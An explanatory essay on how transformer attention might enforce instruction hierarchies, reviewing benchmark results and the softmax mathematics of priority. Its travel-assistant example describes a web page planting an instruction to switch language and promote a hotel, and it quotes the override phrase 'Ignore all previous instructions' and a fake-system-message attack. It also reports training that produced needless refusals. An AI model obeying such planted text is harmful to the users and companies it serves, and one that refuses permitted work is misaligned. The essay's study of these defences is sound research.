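# How transformers could implement priority and precedence rules through attention competition

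## What is an instruction conflict, and how does attention work?

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text, and nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. Companies turn such a model into an assistant by feeding it one long text that mixes their own instructions, users' requests, and material that software tools fetch. An instruction conflict arises when two of these sources give incompatible instructions. Developers want the model to follow the more trusted source, and they call the intended ranking an instruction hierarchy. In a transformer, attention carries information from one place in the text to another by dividing a fixed total of weight among the earlier places, so those places in effect compete for weight. A model might apply the hierarchy through this competition, with the higher-ranked instruction drawing weight away from the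 lower-ranked one. Finding out whether it could takes both mathematics and experiments.

Take a travel company that puts a chat assistant on its website. The company's instructions tell the model to answer only in English. A customer asks for a list of museums in Lyon, in French. The model calls a search tool, and one of the pages that comes back contains, somewhere below the opening hours, a sentence telling any AI assistant to reply in German and recommend a certain hotel. The company, the customer and a stranger with a web page have now each given an order about the language of the same reply, and no reply can satisfy all of them. (Security researchers call the stranger's sentence an indirect prompt injection, because it arrives through a tool and not from the person typing.)

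### From separate messages to one stream

The software around the model stores these texts as a list of separate messages. Each message has a role, which is a label for its source: system for the company's rules, user for the customer, assistant for the model's own earlier output, and tool for what the search returned. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, explains that a template converts this list into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before the model receives it. The template also inserts control tokens to show where each message begins and ends.

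In rough outline, the travel assistant's sequence starts with a marker that opens the system turn, followed by the English-only rule. Another marker opens the user's turn, which contains the request for French. The assistant's call to the search tool comes next, followed by a marker for tool output and the whole web page, including its stray sentence. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model starts writing from there. This last marker matters in many models because without it, Hugging Face warns, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

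The format is a convention, and a model learns only the one used in its training. Hugging Face compares two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One's format puts each user message between an opening and a closing marker, and the other's puts a marker for the speaker's role before every message. Both models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

A role tag is a handful of tokens in a stream that may hold thousands. In the standard design, the word "French" enters the model as the same list of numbers whether it came from the company, the customer or the web page. The model can distinguish these sources only by the nearby tags, the word's position in the stream or the wording around it. Wording is a poor guide, since anyone can write in the style of a system message. One of the attacks that Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tried on OpenAI's models in *IH-Challenge*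 planted a fake system message and used it to hand authority to the attacker.

### The ranking developers intend

The idea of training a model to rank instructions comes from OpenAI. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program, including a stranger's, with full administrator rights. It proposed giving system messages the highest privilege, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and then tool outputs.

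Their ranking applies only where instructions clash. If the system message sets up a car-sales assistant and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the request is "aligned" with the higher instruction and the model should comply. A user who tells the same assistant that it is now a gardening helper has given a "misaligned" instruction, which the model should ignore if it can and refuse if it can't. In the travel example, the French request is aligned until the company adds its rule about English. Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in text the model retrieves while browsing as misaligned, and trained the model to answer as though the planted text were absent.

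Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, later wrote the rule down formally, with a developer role between system and user. Start with the set $R_0$ of all possible replies. Go down the roles from the highest, and let $A_i$ be the set of replies that the $i$-th role's instructions allow. The set $R_i$ that remains after role $i$ is then

$$
R_i = R_{i-1} \cap A_i \ \text{ if the two sets overlap, and } \ R_i = R_{i-1} \ \text{ if they do not.}
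$$

The company's rule limits the set of allowed replies to those in English. The customer's request allows only replies in French. No reply satisfies both, so the set stays the same. The German sentence leaves it unchanged for the same reason. If the customer had instead asked for fewer than fifty words, many replies would have satisfied both instructions, so both would have counted.

Now suppose the customer wants French *and* fewer than fifty words. Read literally, the formula drops both wishes, because no English reply can satisfy them together. Surely nobody wants that. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, instead works instruction by instruction. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*,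 Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version and found the Spec's ranking, called the chain of command, fundamentally unchanged.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the edition of a year earlier, sets that chain out in full. Root rules come first, which nobody can override in a conversation. Below them stand system, developer and user instructions, and then guidelines, which are defaults that even a hint from context can displace. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority at all. The model should collect every candidate instruction, give each the authority of the message it came from, and discard those that conflict with a higher one. (The Spec reserves "system" for OpenAI's own messages and gives its business customers the developer role. Many open models have no developer role, and there a rule like the travel company's goes in the system message.)

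Some details of the Spec are harder to implement than "system beats user". Between instructions of the same rank, the later one wins. If the customer changes her mind and asks for Italian, Italian replaces French, but English still beats both, although the company's rule is the oldest text in the stream. A mechanism that simply favoured recent text or early text would get one of those two cases wrong. Role tags also don't fully determine authority. An email that the customer pastes in quotation marks is inside the user's turn but has none of the user's authority. Having no authority also differs from having the lowest rank. If the web page asked for bullet points, no higher-ranked instruction would conflict with that, so a model following the formula of Guo and colleagues would comply, whereas a model following the Spec would by default ignore the request. However, a clarification of October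 2025, recorded in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, allows models to sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, where that fits what the user wants.

To obey the hierarchy, the model must override only the part of the customer's message about French. It still has to read her message to learn that she wants museums in Lyon.

### The residual stream

A transformer processes the token sequence in layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of this process that most work on the inner mechanisms of language models now uses. Every token position has a vector, a list of numbers that at first represents only the token itself. Each layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands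 in large ones. What a layer writes stays there for later layers unless one of them actively removes it.

A transformer has attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron, a small conventional network), which transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. The travel assistant's reply begins at the marker that opens its turn. If "Here" scores highest there, the customer will probably get a reply in English, and if "Voici" does, in French.

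The marker's vector initially contains no information about the company's rule. Any information about English, French or Lyon that the model uses at that position must have arrived through attention, perhaps via several intermediate positions. Attention therefore plays some part in every resolved conflict. Whether it also chooses between the instructions or only delivers the information is a separate question.

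### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Write $x_t$ for the residual stream vector at the position that receives information, here the opening marker of the reply, and $x_i$ for the vector at some position $i$ that may send it. The head first computes three kinds of vector:

$$
q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i .
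$$

The query $q_t$ encodes what the receiving position searches for. The key $k_i$ encodes what position $i$ offers as a match, and the value $v_i$ holds what position $i$ will send if the head attends to it. The head then compares the query with each key by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way:

$$
s_{ti} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}} .
$$

This is the attention score. The number $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors are long. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

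$$
a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(s_{ti})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(s_{tj})} .
$$

Finally the head mixes the values in proportion to the weights, and an output matrix converts the mixture into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position $t$:

$$
h_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i .
$$

Suppose only three positions matter to a head, the words "English", "French" and "German", and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the head writes a blend that is about two-thirds the value from "English". The weights always sum to one, so raising one key's score lowers the weight of every other key. We call this effect key competition.

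The sums run only over positions up to $t$ because these models process text from left to right, and no position receives information from later ones. When the system message comes first, the model computes that message's vectors without any influence from the customer's request, so nothing at those positions can indicate that a conflict exists. The two instructions can first interact in the customer's message, and after that in the web page or the reply.

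### Where a head attends and what it copies

The four matrices fall into two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only through their combined effect on the scores, and Elhage and colleagues call this pair the QK circuit. $W_V$ and $W_O$, the OV circuit, together determine what the head writes once the weights are set. Which positions a head takes information from is therefore separate from what it does with that information.

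The word with the most attention weight doesn't necessarily win, though people often read pictures of attention weights that way. The effect of attending to a word depends on the head's OV circuit. Many heads copy, meaning that attending to a word makes the same word likelier in the output. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads did so to a significant degree. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* also describes suppression heads, whose OV circuits push down the token they attend to. A head that puts nearly all its weight on "French" might therefore help keep the reply in English. The same notes point out that a head can also attend to the right token and write something irrelevant.

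In a thought experiment from Elhage and colleagues, a model runs once while every attention weight is recorded, then runs again with the weights frozen at those values. In a simplified transformer with no MLP layers, the output scores on the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so the tokens' contributions add up and no token can change another's contribution. Any rule of the form "ignore this instruction if that one is present" therefore has to work through changes in the attention weights in such a model. Real language models also have MLP layers, which aren't linear, so one instruction can cancel another even when the attention weights stay the same.

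Attention heads can also use the output of heads in earlier layers. In the first layer, a key depends only on the token and its position, so the keys for "French" in a system message and "French" in a user message differ only by position. A first-layer head may copy information from the role tag into the vector at "French", and keys in later layers can then reflect the role. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, and they call the corresponding effect on queries Q-composition. A head would need this kind of composition to score instructions by rank rather than only by position.

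### Three jobs within one rule

To follow a precedence rule, a model therefore has to do three things. It has to *mark* each piece of text with its source, or at least its authority, *choose* between conflicting instructions, and *act* on the choice, which for the travel assistant means writing the whole reply in English. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a common diagnosis of prompt injection, that models lack a mechanism to tell instructions from data or to enforce a priority order among conflicting sources. This diagnosis relates to marking and choosing. Failures at all three steps can look the same from outside. A reply in French could mean that the model mismarked the sources, that it marked them correctly but chose the wrong instruction, or that it chose English and then slid into French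 because the customer's words were in its context.

Competition between keys might determine which instruction the model follows. In the simplest version, a single head has a query that matches instructions about language, and keys score higher when their source ranks higher. If the higher-ranked source says "English" and the lower-ranked one says "French", "English" gets most of the attention weight, so the head mostly copies "English".

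A transformer could also resolve the conflict without this kind of competition. One head might attend to the company's rule and another to the customer's request, each adding its own vector to the residual stream, where the larger contribution prevails. The conflict might instead be resolved earlier, at the customer's own words. A head there could attend back to the English-only rule and change the vector at "French". Later heads would then give the word the same weight, but the value they pick up would no longer call for French. A suppression head could also resolve the conflict. Or attention might pass on both instructions intact, and an MLP layer might determine which one the model follows.

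All of these would produce the same English reply, and deleting the company's rule would bring the French back in every case, so we can't tell them apart by the model's behaviour. They differ internally. If a single head makes the choice by key competition, deleting the rule should shift that head's weight to "French". If two heads add up separate contributions, the head that attends to "French" gives it the same weight with or without the rule.

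## Do models follow the intended order of precedence?

In conflict tests from 2025 and 2026, the share of replies that followed the higher-ranked instruction ranged from a few per cent for some models to nearly a hundred for others. It also varied with the subject and wording of the instructions, and with whether the lower-ranked one came from a user or a tool. A proposed mechanism has to explain both the successes and the failures, including why some models follow an instruction less often because it is in the system message.

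### The same instructions with and without the system role

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled of these tests in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They wrote 41 pairs of instructions that no single reply can satisfy, such as answering in JSON (a data format for programs) or in plain English, in the past or the present tense, or starting with "Hello" or "Greetings". For each pair, a short program checks which instruction a reply followed. With 50 tasks and five wordings of each side of a conflict, the test came to 114,800 prompts for each of eight models.

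The experiment had four conditions. In condition A, the system message contained one instruction and the user's message contained only the task. In condition B, the user's message contained the instruction and there was no system message. In condition C, the system message contained one instruction and the user's message contained its opposite. In condition D, the user's message contained both conflicting instructions. Each pair of instructions was tested both ways round, so that a model's tendency to favor plain English over JSON wouldn't be mistaken for a tendency to prioritize one role over another.

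Conditions A and B test whether the models can carry out the instructions at all. Every model's compliance was at least 0.94, whichever message held the instruction. In condition C, the system compliance rate (the share of conflict trials in which the reply follows the system instruction and not the user's) ranged from 0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to 0.96.

That spread doesn't yet show what the role tags do. The system message comes first in the stream, so a model that simply preferred the first instruction would look obedient, and one that preferred the last would look rebellious. Condition D deals with this. Balp-Straffon and colleagues define the System Authority Delta as

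$$
\text{SAD} = \text{SCR}_C^{\text{bare}} - D_{\text{first}} .
$$

The first term is the system compliance rate when the system instruction has no added emphasis. The second is how often the model follows the first instruction when the same two conflicting instructions are both in the user's message. Delta is positive if the system role made the model more likely to follow the instruction, and negative if less likely.

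| Model | System Authority Delta | Regime | Replies that comment on the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | hierarchy | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | hierarchy | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | hierarchy | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | no effect | 34.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | no effect | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | anti-hierarchy | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | anti-hierarchy | 6.3% |
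| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | anti-hierarchy | 5.9% |

The system role made Gemma-4-31B favour the first instruction 45 points more often. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the model must have favoured that instruction in at most 55% of the control trials, where both instructions came from the user. The system role lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate by 29 points, so its control rate must have been at least 29%. Moving a rule from the user's turn to the system message would have made Llama-3.1-8B *less* likely to obey it.

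The near-zero Delta for Gemma-3-27B is probably due to its chat template, which has no separate system role and pastes the system text into the user's turn. Conditions C and D therefore reach the model as nearly the same tokens. The measure should give a Delta of about zero in that case, so the result is reassuring.

Within the Gemma-4 family, the Delta rises with size, from −0.03 on E2B, the smallest, to +0.19 on E4B and +0.45 on the 31B model. But these are only three models, and Google may have trained them differently. The two Llamas, from slightly different releases, have almost the same Delta even though one has nearly nine times as many parameters, so size alone probably doesn't explain the differences.

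The effect of wording also differs by regime. When the user's instruction began with "Ignore all previous instructions", the system compliance rate fell to 0.02 or less on both Llamas, but the three hierarchy models showed no comparable drop. A system message that declared its configuration locked, with absolute priority over user input, raised compliance by 0.27 on gpt-oss-20b and barely changed it on Llama-3.1-8B.

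All 41 conflicts concern format, wording or style, because a program can check those. Even so, Balp-Straffon and colleagues had to revise 19 of the 41 programs after auditing the replies. It is still unknown whether the three regimes would look the same for safety rules.

### Titles, experts and majorities

An earlier test included the travel company's exact problem, where the system message requires English but the user demands French. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined six such conflicts with 100 everyday writing tasks and tested six models from around 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two Llama models and a small Qwen model.

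Given a single instruction, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When instructions conflicted, the average share of replies that followed only the system instruction ranged from 9.6% (Qwen) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini). Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message helped, but the best result on short prompts was only 63.8%, from GPT-4o.

The content of the instructions also affected which one the models followed. All six favored lower case over capitals, more sentences over fewer, and omitting keywords over including them, whichever role gave the instruction. In the language conflict, Qwen always followed the user's instruction. An average over conflicts therefore mixes the effect of roles with biases unrelated to roles.

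Geng and colleagues then tested three of the models without the role labels. They put both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or 90% of experts and a minority. Among replies that followed exactly one instruction, they measured how often it was the one from the CEO, the *Nature* paper or the expert majority.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
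| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every social cue influenced every model more than the role labels did. Geng and colleagues suggest that models pick up social hierarchies from the large amount of human text in pretraining, but learn system and user roles later and less deeply.

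The comparison makes the social cues look somewhat more effective than they are. Geng and colleagues varied both the order of the two instructions and which one got the dominant label, so a model that ignored the labels would score about 50%. The CEO label barely affected Qwen, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern's instruction about twice as often as the CEO's. Only the majority cue clearly shifted all three models in the expected direction. In the role test, the system instruction always came before the user's, so a low score could come from a preference for recent text as well as from ignoring roles.

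### Conflicts that arrive through tools

Tool output has the least authority, and older models often obeyed it anyway. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models from the GPT, Claude 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen-2 families on nine tasks. Each task came in three versions: one with all the instructions merged into a single user message, one with them spread over several roles but in agreement, and one in which they conflicted.

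GPT-4o averaged 91.9, 91.0 and 70.0 on the three. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 92.3 to 78.8 when the text was divided among roles, and to 14.0 when the roles disagreed. In the tool tasks, the stray instruction was either part of the content that the tool fetched or something an attacker had added to it. GPT-4o scored 63.8 on the first kind and 62.5 on the second, Llama-3.1-70B scored 2.2 and 14.0, and GPT-4o mini scored 43.6 and zero.

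Tone and position, which have nothing to do with rank, also affected the scores. In the text-generation tasks, the average score was 28.3 when both instructions were mildly worded. A stricter system instruction raised it to 50.6, and a stricter conflicting instruction lowered it to 10.4. In two-turn conversations, the models averaged 59.5 when only the earlier turn went against the system's formatting rule, but 17.7 when the current request did too. When the rule was in the current turn and the contrary request was in the previous one, they scored 84.2, almost as well as with no conflict. Models learn in training to follow a user's latest request, which leads to errors when that request conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction.

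Zhang and colleagues also tried telling the models the ranking in a paragraph at the top of the system message, but it made no noticeable difference. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports only limited gains from the same paragraph.

### What has changed since

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best in *Control Illusion*, and GPT-4o did best in IHEval. Both papers credit OpenAI's training on the hierarchy. Guo and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini further on the hierarchy. An attacking model wrote lower-ranked messages designed to make it break a rule, and a program rewarded replies that followed the rule. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

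The gains varied between pairs of roles. On OpenAI's internal set of multi-turn conversations, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 for system against user and from 0.83 to 0.95 for developer against user, but stayed at 0.86 for system against developer. Human attackers, who had unlimited attempts and a bounty for each success, broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained one on 11.7%. The retrained model did slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

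OpenAI's largest models now get nearly perfect scores on the company's own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, and more often when the attack came through tools or outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its successor scored 99.99% on instruction hierarchy tests. Robustness to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of about eighteen. GPT-Red, an automated attacker, produces the attacks in these tests. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so high scores are less surprising than they would be on unfamiliar attacks.

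Tests from outside the company show more uneven results across the industry. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, some now several releases old, on 2,323 conflict scenarios. In some scenarios, the model worked as an agent that chose which tools to call, and it encountered the planted instruction during the task.

| Model | System over user | User over tool |
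| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok 4.20 obeys the system over the user about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 does, but it is far worse at ignoring tool output. A model can evidently learn one part of the ranking without learning the rest, and a mechanism that explains one part may not explain another.

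The travel assistant's German sentence would have a good chance of working on many of these models. On average, they resisted a change of language planted in tool output only 45.9% of the time, compared with 94.0% for a planted instruction to close other customers' support tickets. Part of that gap may come from the scoring. McCauley and colleagues count any instruction in tool output as unauthorised, even one that conflicts with nothing, so a model that followed Guo and colleagues' formula would score lower here.

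Explicit warnings now help some models a great deal. The 32 configurations averaged 63.4% when the system message had no warning about tool output and 76.2% when it had a detailed one. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%.

Even the models at the top of that table do poorly when the ranking is new to them. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from IHEval's) tests models with instructions of up to 12 ranks inside a single message. Each instruction has a numbered privilege tag, and the prompt includes the rule that lower numbers take precedence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the paper's benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, with 42.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%.

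Those scores look worse than they are, because a model passes a task only if it satisfies every winning instruction. The coding tasks have six winning style rules on average, and the code must also work. A model that got each of six rules right 87% of the time, independently, would pass about 43% of tasks. A more informative experiment kept the number of winning rules fixed while increasing the ranks from 6 to 12 and the conflicting pairs from none to as many as 11. Every model's accuracy fell, by between 6.8 and 24.1 points. Written reasoning also mattered. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks without any and 60.9% with a lot of it. That model seems to need many steps to apply an unfamiliar ranking, which is hard to reconcile with a single head choosing in one pass.

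*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds training examples from pairs of incompatible text-processing instructions, then uses parts of IHEval and *IH-Benchmark* to test whether the training generalizes to other conflicts.

### A misread source or an ignored ranking?

A French reply from the travel assistant can result from an error in marking the sources or in choosing between them. A compliance rate can't separate the two, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a model attributes the two instructions to the right roles with probability $m$, and otherwise swaps them. Suppose it then follows the one it takes to be higher with probability $c$. The system instruction wins if the model gets both steps right or both wrong:

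$$
P = mc + (1-m)(1-c) .
$$

Llama-3.1-8B's rate of 0.10 fits a model that always identifies the source correctly but almost never follows the ranking ($m = 1$, $c = 0.1$) just as well as one that always follows the ranking but nearly always reverses the roles ($m = 0.1$, $c = 1$). The formula is symmetric in $m$ and $c$, so more trials of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these cases.

The System Authority Delta narrows things down a little. A value well away from zero, in either direction, means that the model responds to the role markers in some way. Llama-3.1-8B can't be blind to them, since it treats the same first instruction differently once they set it apart. It may have learned to take orders from user turns and to read system text as background. A value near zero is harder to interpret. Gemma-3-27B had no markers to respond to, but Gemma-4-E2B may have either missed them or registered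 them and made no use of them. (Balp-Straffon and colleagues went on to look for signs of the outcome inside the models, with simple classifiers called linear probes.)

Some replies mention the conflict outright, but the process that produces the comment may not be the one that determines which instruction the model follows. More than a third of Gemma-3-27B's replies mentioned the conflict, and they then followed one side more or less at random. In the main role test of Geng and colleagues, Llama-8B pointed out the contradiction in 15.9% of replies. Among those replies, it followed only the user's instruction in 50.3% and only the system's in 20.4%. GPT-4o pointed it out in 12.0% of replies and followed only the user in 0.7% of those. Llama-8B seems to have detected the conflict but had no working rule for resolving it.

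A model can also identify the source of each instruction and rank the sources correctly, but still fail because it doesn't detect that the instructions conflict. In one IHEval task, the system message contained an instruction to extract the verbs from the user's text, while the user asked for a translation into Spanish. Claude 3 Sonnet responded with the verbs translated into Spanish.

ManyIH-Bench comes closest to testing only how a model chooses between instructions, because each instruction's rank is written beside it and the model doesn't have to work out a role. Yet when Zhang and colleagues shifted the privilege numbers by up to three without changing their order, at least 8% of tasks flipped between pass and fail on five of six models. Misreading the source of an instruction probably doesn't explain these flips. But models may process a number in the text through different mechanisms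 from a role marker, so failures with numbers are little evidence of how models handle roles.

Success is also ambiguous, because a model can keep a secret from a user either by ranking the system message higher or by refusing whenever it sees the word "password". Guo and colleagues encountered this problem when they left out the training tasks that penalise needless refusals. The average hierarchy score rose from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831 and helpfulness fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

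## How could competition among keys implement a priority rule?

In theory, a single attention head can apply the whole ranking of roles in one pass if its attention scores are far enough apart. We picked the scores in the following example by hand to see what softmax allows, and they don't come from any trained model.

### A head with four keys

Suppose a head in the travel assistant is operating at the marker that opens the reply, and its query matches instructions about language. The company's English-only rule scores 9, the customer's request for French scores 6, and the German sentence from the web page scores 3. A fourth key, which scores 0, belongs to an attention sink, a position (often the first token) that receives the weight when no other key matches well.

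The exponentials of these scores are about 8,103, 403, 20 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives the first row of the table. The other rows show what happens when we remove keys, which is also a common way to test whether a key matters in a real model.

| Keys present | System | User | Tool | Sink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| No system key | – | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
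| No system or user key | – | – | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Sink only | – | – | – | 1.000 |

A programmer would write this as a nested if-else with a default. If the system sets a language, use that one; otherwise use the user's, otherwise the tool's, and otherwise do nothing. (OpenAI's Model Spec gives tool text no authority at all, so a head that followed the Spec would need a tool key that scores below the sink.)

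The customer's key has a score of 6 in both of the first two rows, but its weight rises from 0.047 to 0.950. Her request and the query are the same in both, and only the sum that softmax divides by has changed.

The scores go down in steps of 3 because $e^3$ is about 20, so each key gets about 20 times the weight of the next one down. With steps of this size, the top key gets at least $1 - e^{-3}$, or 0.950, of the weight, however many ranks lie below it. More ranks need a wider range of scores, though. The 12 privilege levels of ManyIH-Bench would span 36 points from the top key to the sink. Softmax also works the same way whichever key scores higher, so swapping the 9 and the 6 would produce an anti-hierarchy like the one Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured in two Llama models.

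### Why the default needs a sink

Attention weights must sum to one, so a head always attends to something. If nobody had mentioned a language and there were no sink, this head would spread its weight over words like "museums" and "Lyon" and write a meaningless blend of their values. If there is a sink with a value vector near zero, the head can put most of its weight there and write almost nothing.

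Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks require an attention sink. In the task studied, a model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this with almost no error must put nearly all its attention weight on the first token at every position except the trigger. Roughly, if an ordinary position gave much weight to ordinary tokens, the value matrix would have to shrink those tokens to nothing to keep the output at zero, but the same matrix has to pass on their content at the trigger. The weight must therefore go to the first token, which has no content. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only in some layer and at some position.

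Ran-Milo cites earlier case studies of real heads that behave similarly. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Another, in Llama 2-7B, is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. Both heads have a default branch, but neither ranks its inputs by source.

### The gap that a priority key needs

The four-key example has one key per role. To see what happens with more, take one high-priority key and $m$ rivals that all have the same lower score, and call the difference between the two scores $\Delta$. The priority key's weight is

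$$
a = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + m} .
$$

Solving for the gap that gives it a weight of at least $p$ yields

$$
\Delta \ \ge\ \ln m + \ln\frac{p}{1-p} ,
$$

and for $p = 0.95$ the right-hand side is $\ln(19m)$. That is 2.9 for one rival, about 7.5 for a hundred and 12.2 for ten thousand. Half the weight takes a gap of $\ln m$, which agrees with the rule of thumb in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

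The score gap needed to keep a key's weight steady grows only with the logarithm of the number of competing tokens, but a head with fixed scores can't widen its gap when the input gets longer. Suppose the customer writes a long message about how much she would like an answer in French, and 100 of its tokens score 6. The company's key, still at 9, drops from 0.95 of the weight to about 0.17. It still has about twenty times the weight of any other key, and would stand out in a picture of the attention pattern. But the customer's tokens together hold 0.83 of the weight, so they dominate the head's output.

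The company's rule also has more than one token, and its share of attention depends on the ratio of its token count to the competing instruction's. If 20 of its tokens score 9, the rule's share recovers to 0.80. A short rule therefore loses attention to a competing instruction more easily than a long one does, at least in a head that scores every token of an instruction alike. A head that first gathered each instruction into a single position, such as its final full stop, would avoid most of this problem.

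### Can real heads produce such gaps?

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of the length effect. If the scores in a head differ by at most $\delta$, then with $n$ keys no weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$. The paper also shows that a transformer with a finite vocabulary has bounded scores in every layer. So in any head that attends over the whole input, every weight must shrink towards zero as the input grows.

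That result describes the limit, but real inputs are finite, and whether it matters at ordinary lengths depends on the range $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured $\delta$ in two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over heads was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. By the gap formula, a head with a range of 5.69 could keep 95% of the weight on one key against at most 15 other keys. Against 4,000, it could keep about 7%, and only if all the others had the lowest score in the range.

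The range varied a lot between heads, however, and the widest was 14.78 in the smaller model and 32.74 in the larger. A gap of 11.2 is enough to keep 0.95 of the attention on one key against 4,000 others. Some heads have a wide enough range for that, and for the four-key rule, which needs 9. Twelve ranks in steps of 3 would exceed even 32.74. A single code file is a small sample, and these measurements don't show that the widest heads have anything to do with instructions.

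A sink still requires a wide range of scores, because it has to outscore all the ordinary words in the stream. With 10,000 of them, it would need to score 12.2 points above them to keep 0.95 of the weight by default. The system key scores another 9 points above the sink, so the total range is about 21 points.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observed the length effect in a trained model in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They trained a small model, BlockSearch, to name the document in its context that answers a question, using 256 documents at a time, and then tested it with up to 10,000. They split one attention layer's output into the part from the right document and the part from all the others, counting values as well as weights. The right document's part was 0.91 times the size of the whole output with 500 documents, but only 0.01 times with 10,000. The whole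 output shrank by only 36%, so the layer still produced a sizeable vector, but almost all of it came from irrelevant documents.

With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, although the model answered only 18.8% correctly. As in the example of the hundred French tokens, a key can have the highest single weight and still be outweighed by the others combined. The number of documents wasn't the only cause, because the right document's own score also fell as others were added. *SharpDraft* (2026), which studies small models that draft text for larger ones to check, also separates the effect of the number of keys from that of the contrast between the top scores and the rest. The gap formula covers only the number of keys. These tests used documents that answer questions, so a system rule may not fade in the same way as a chat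 gets longer.

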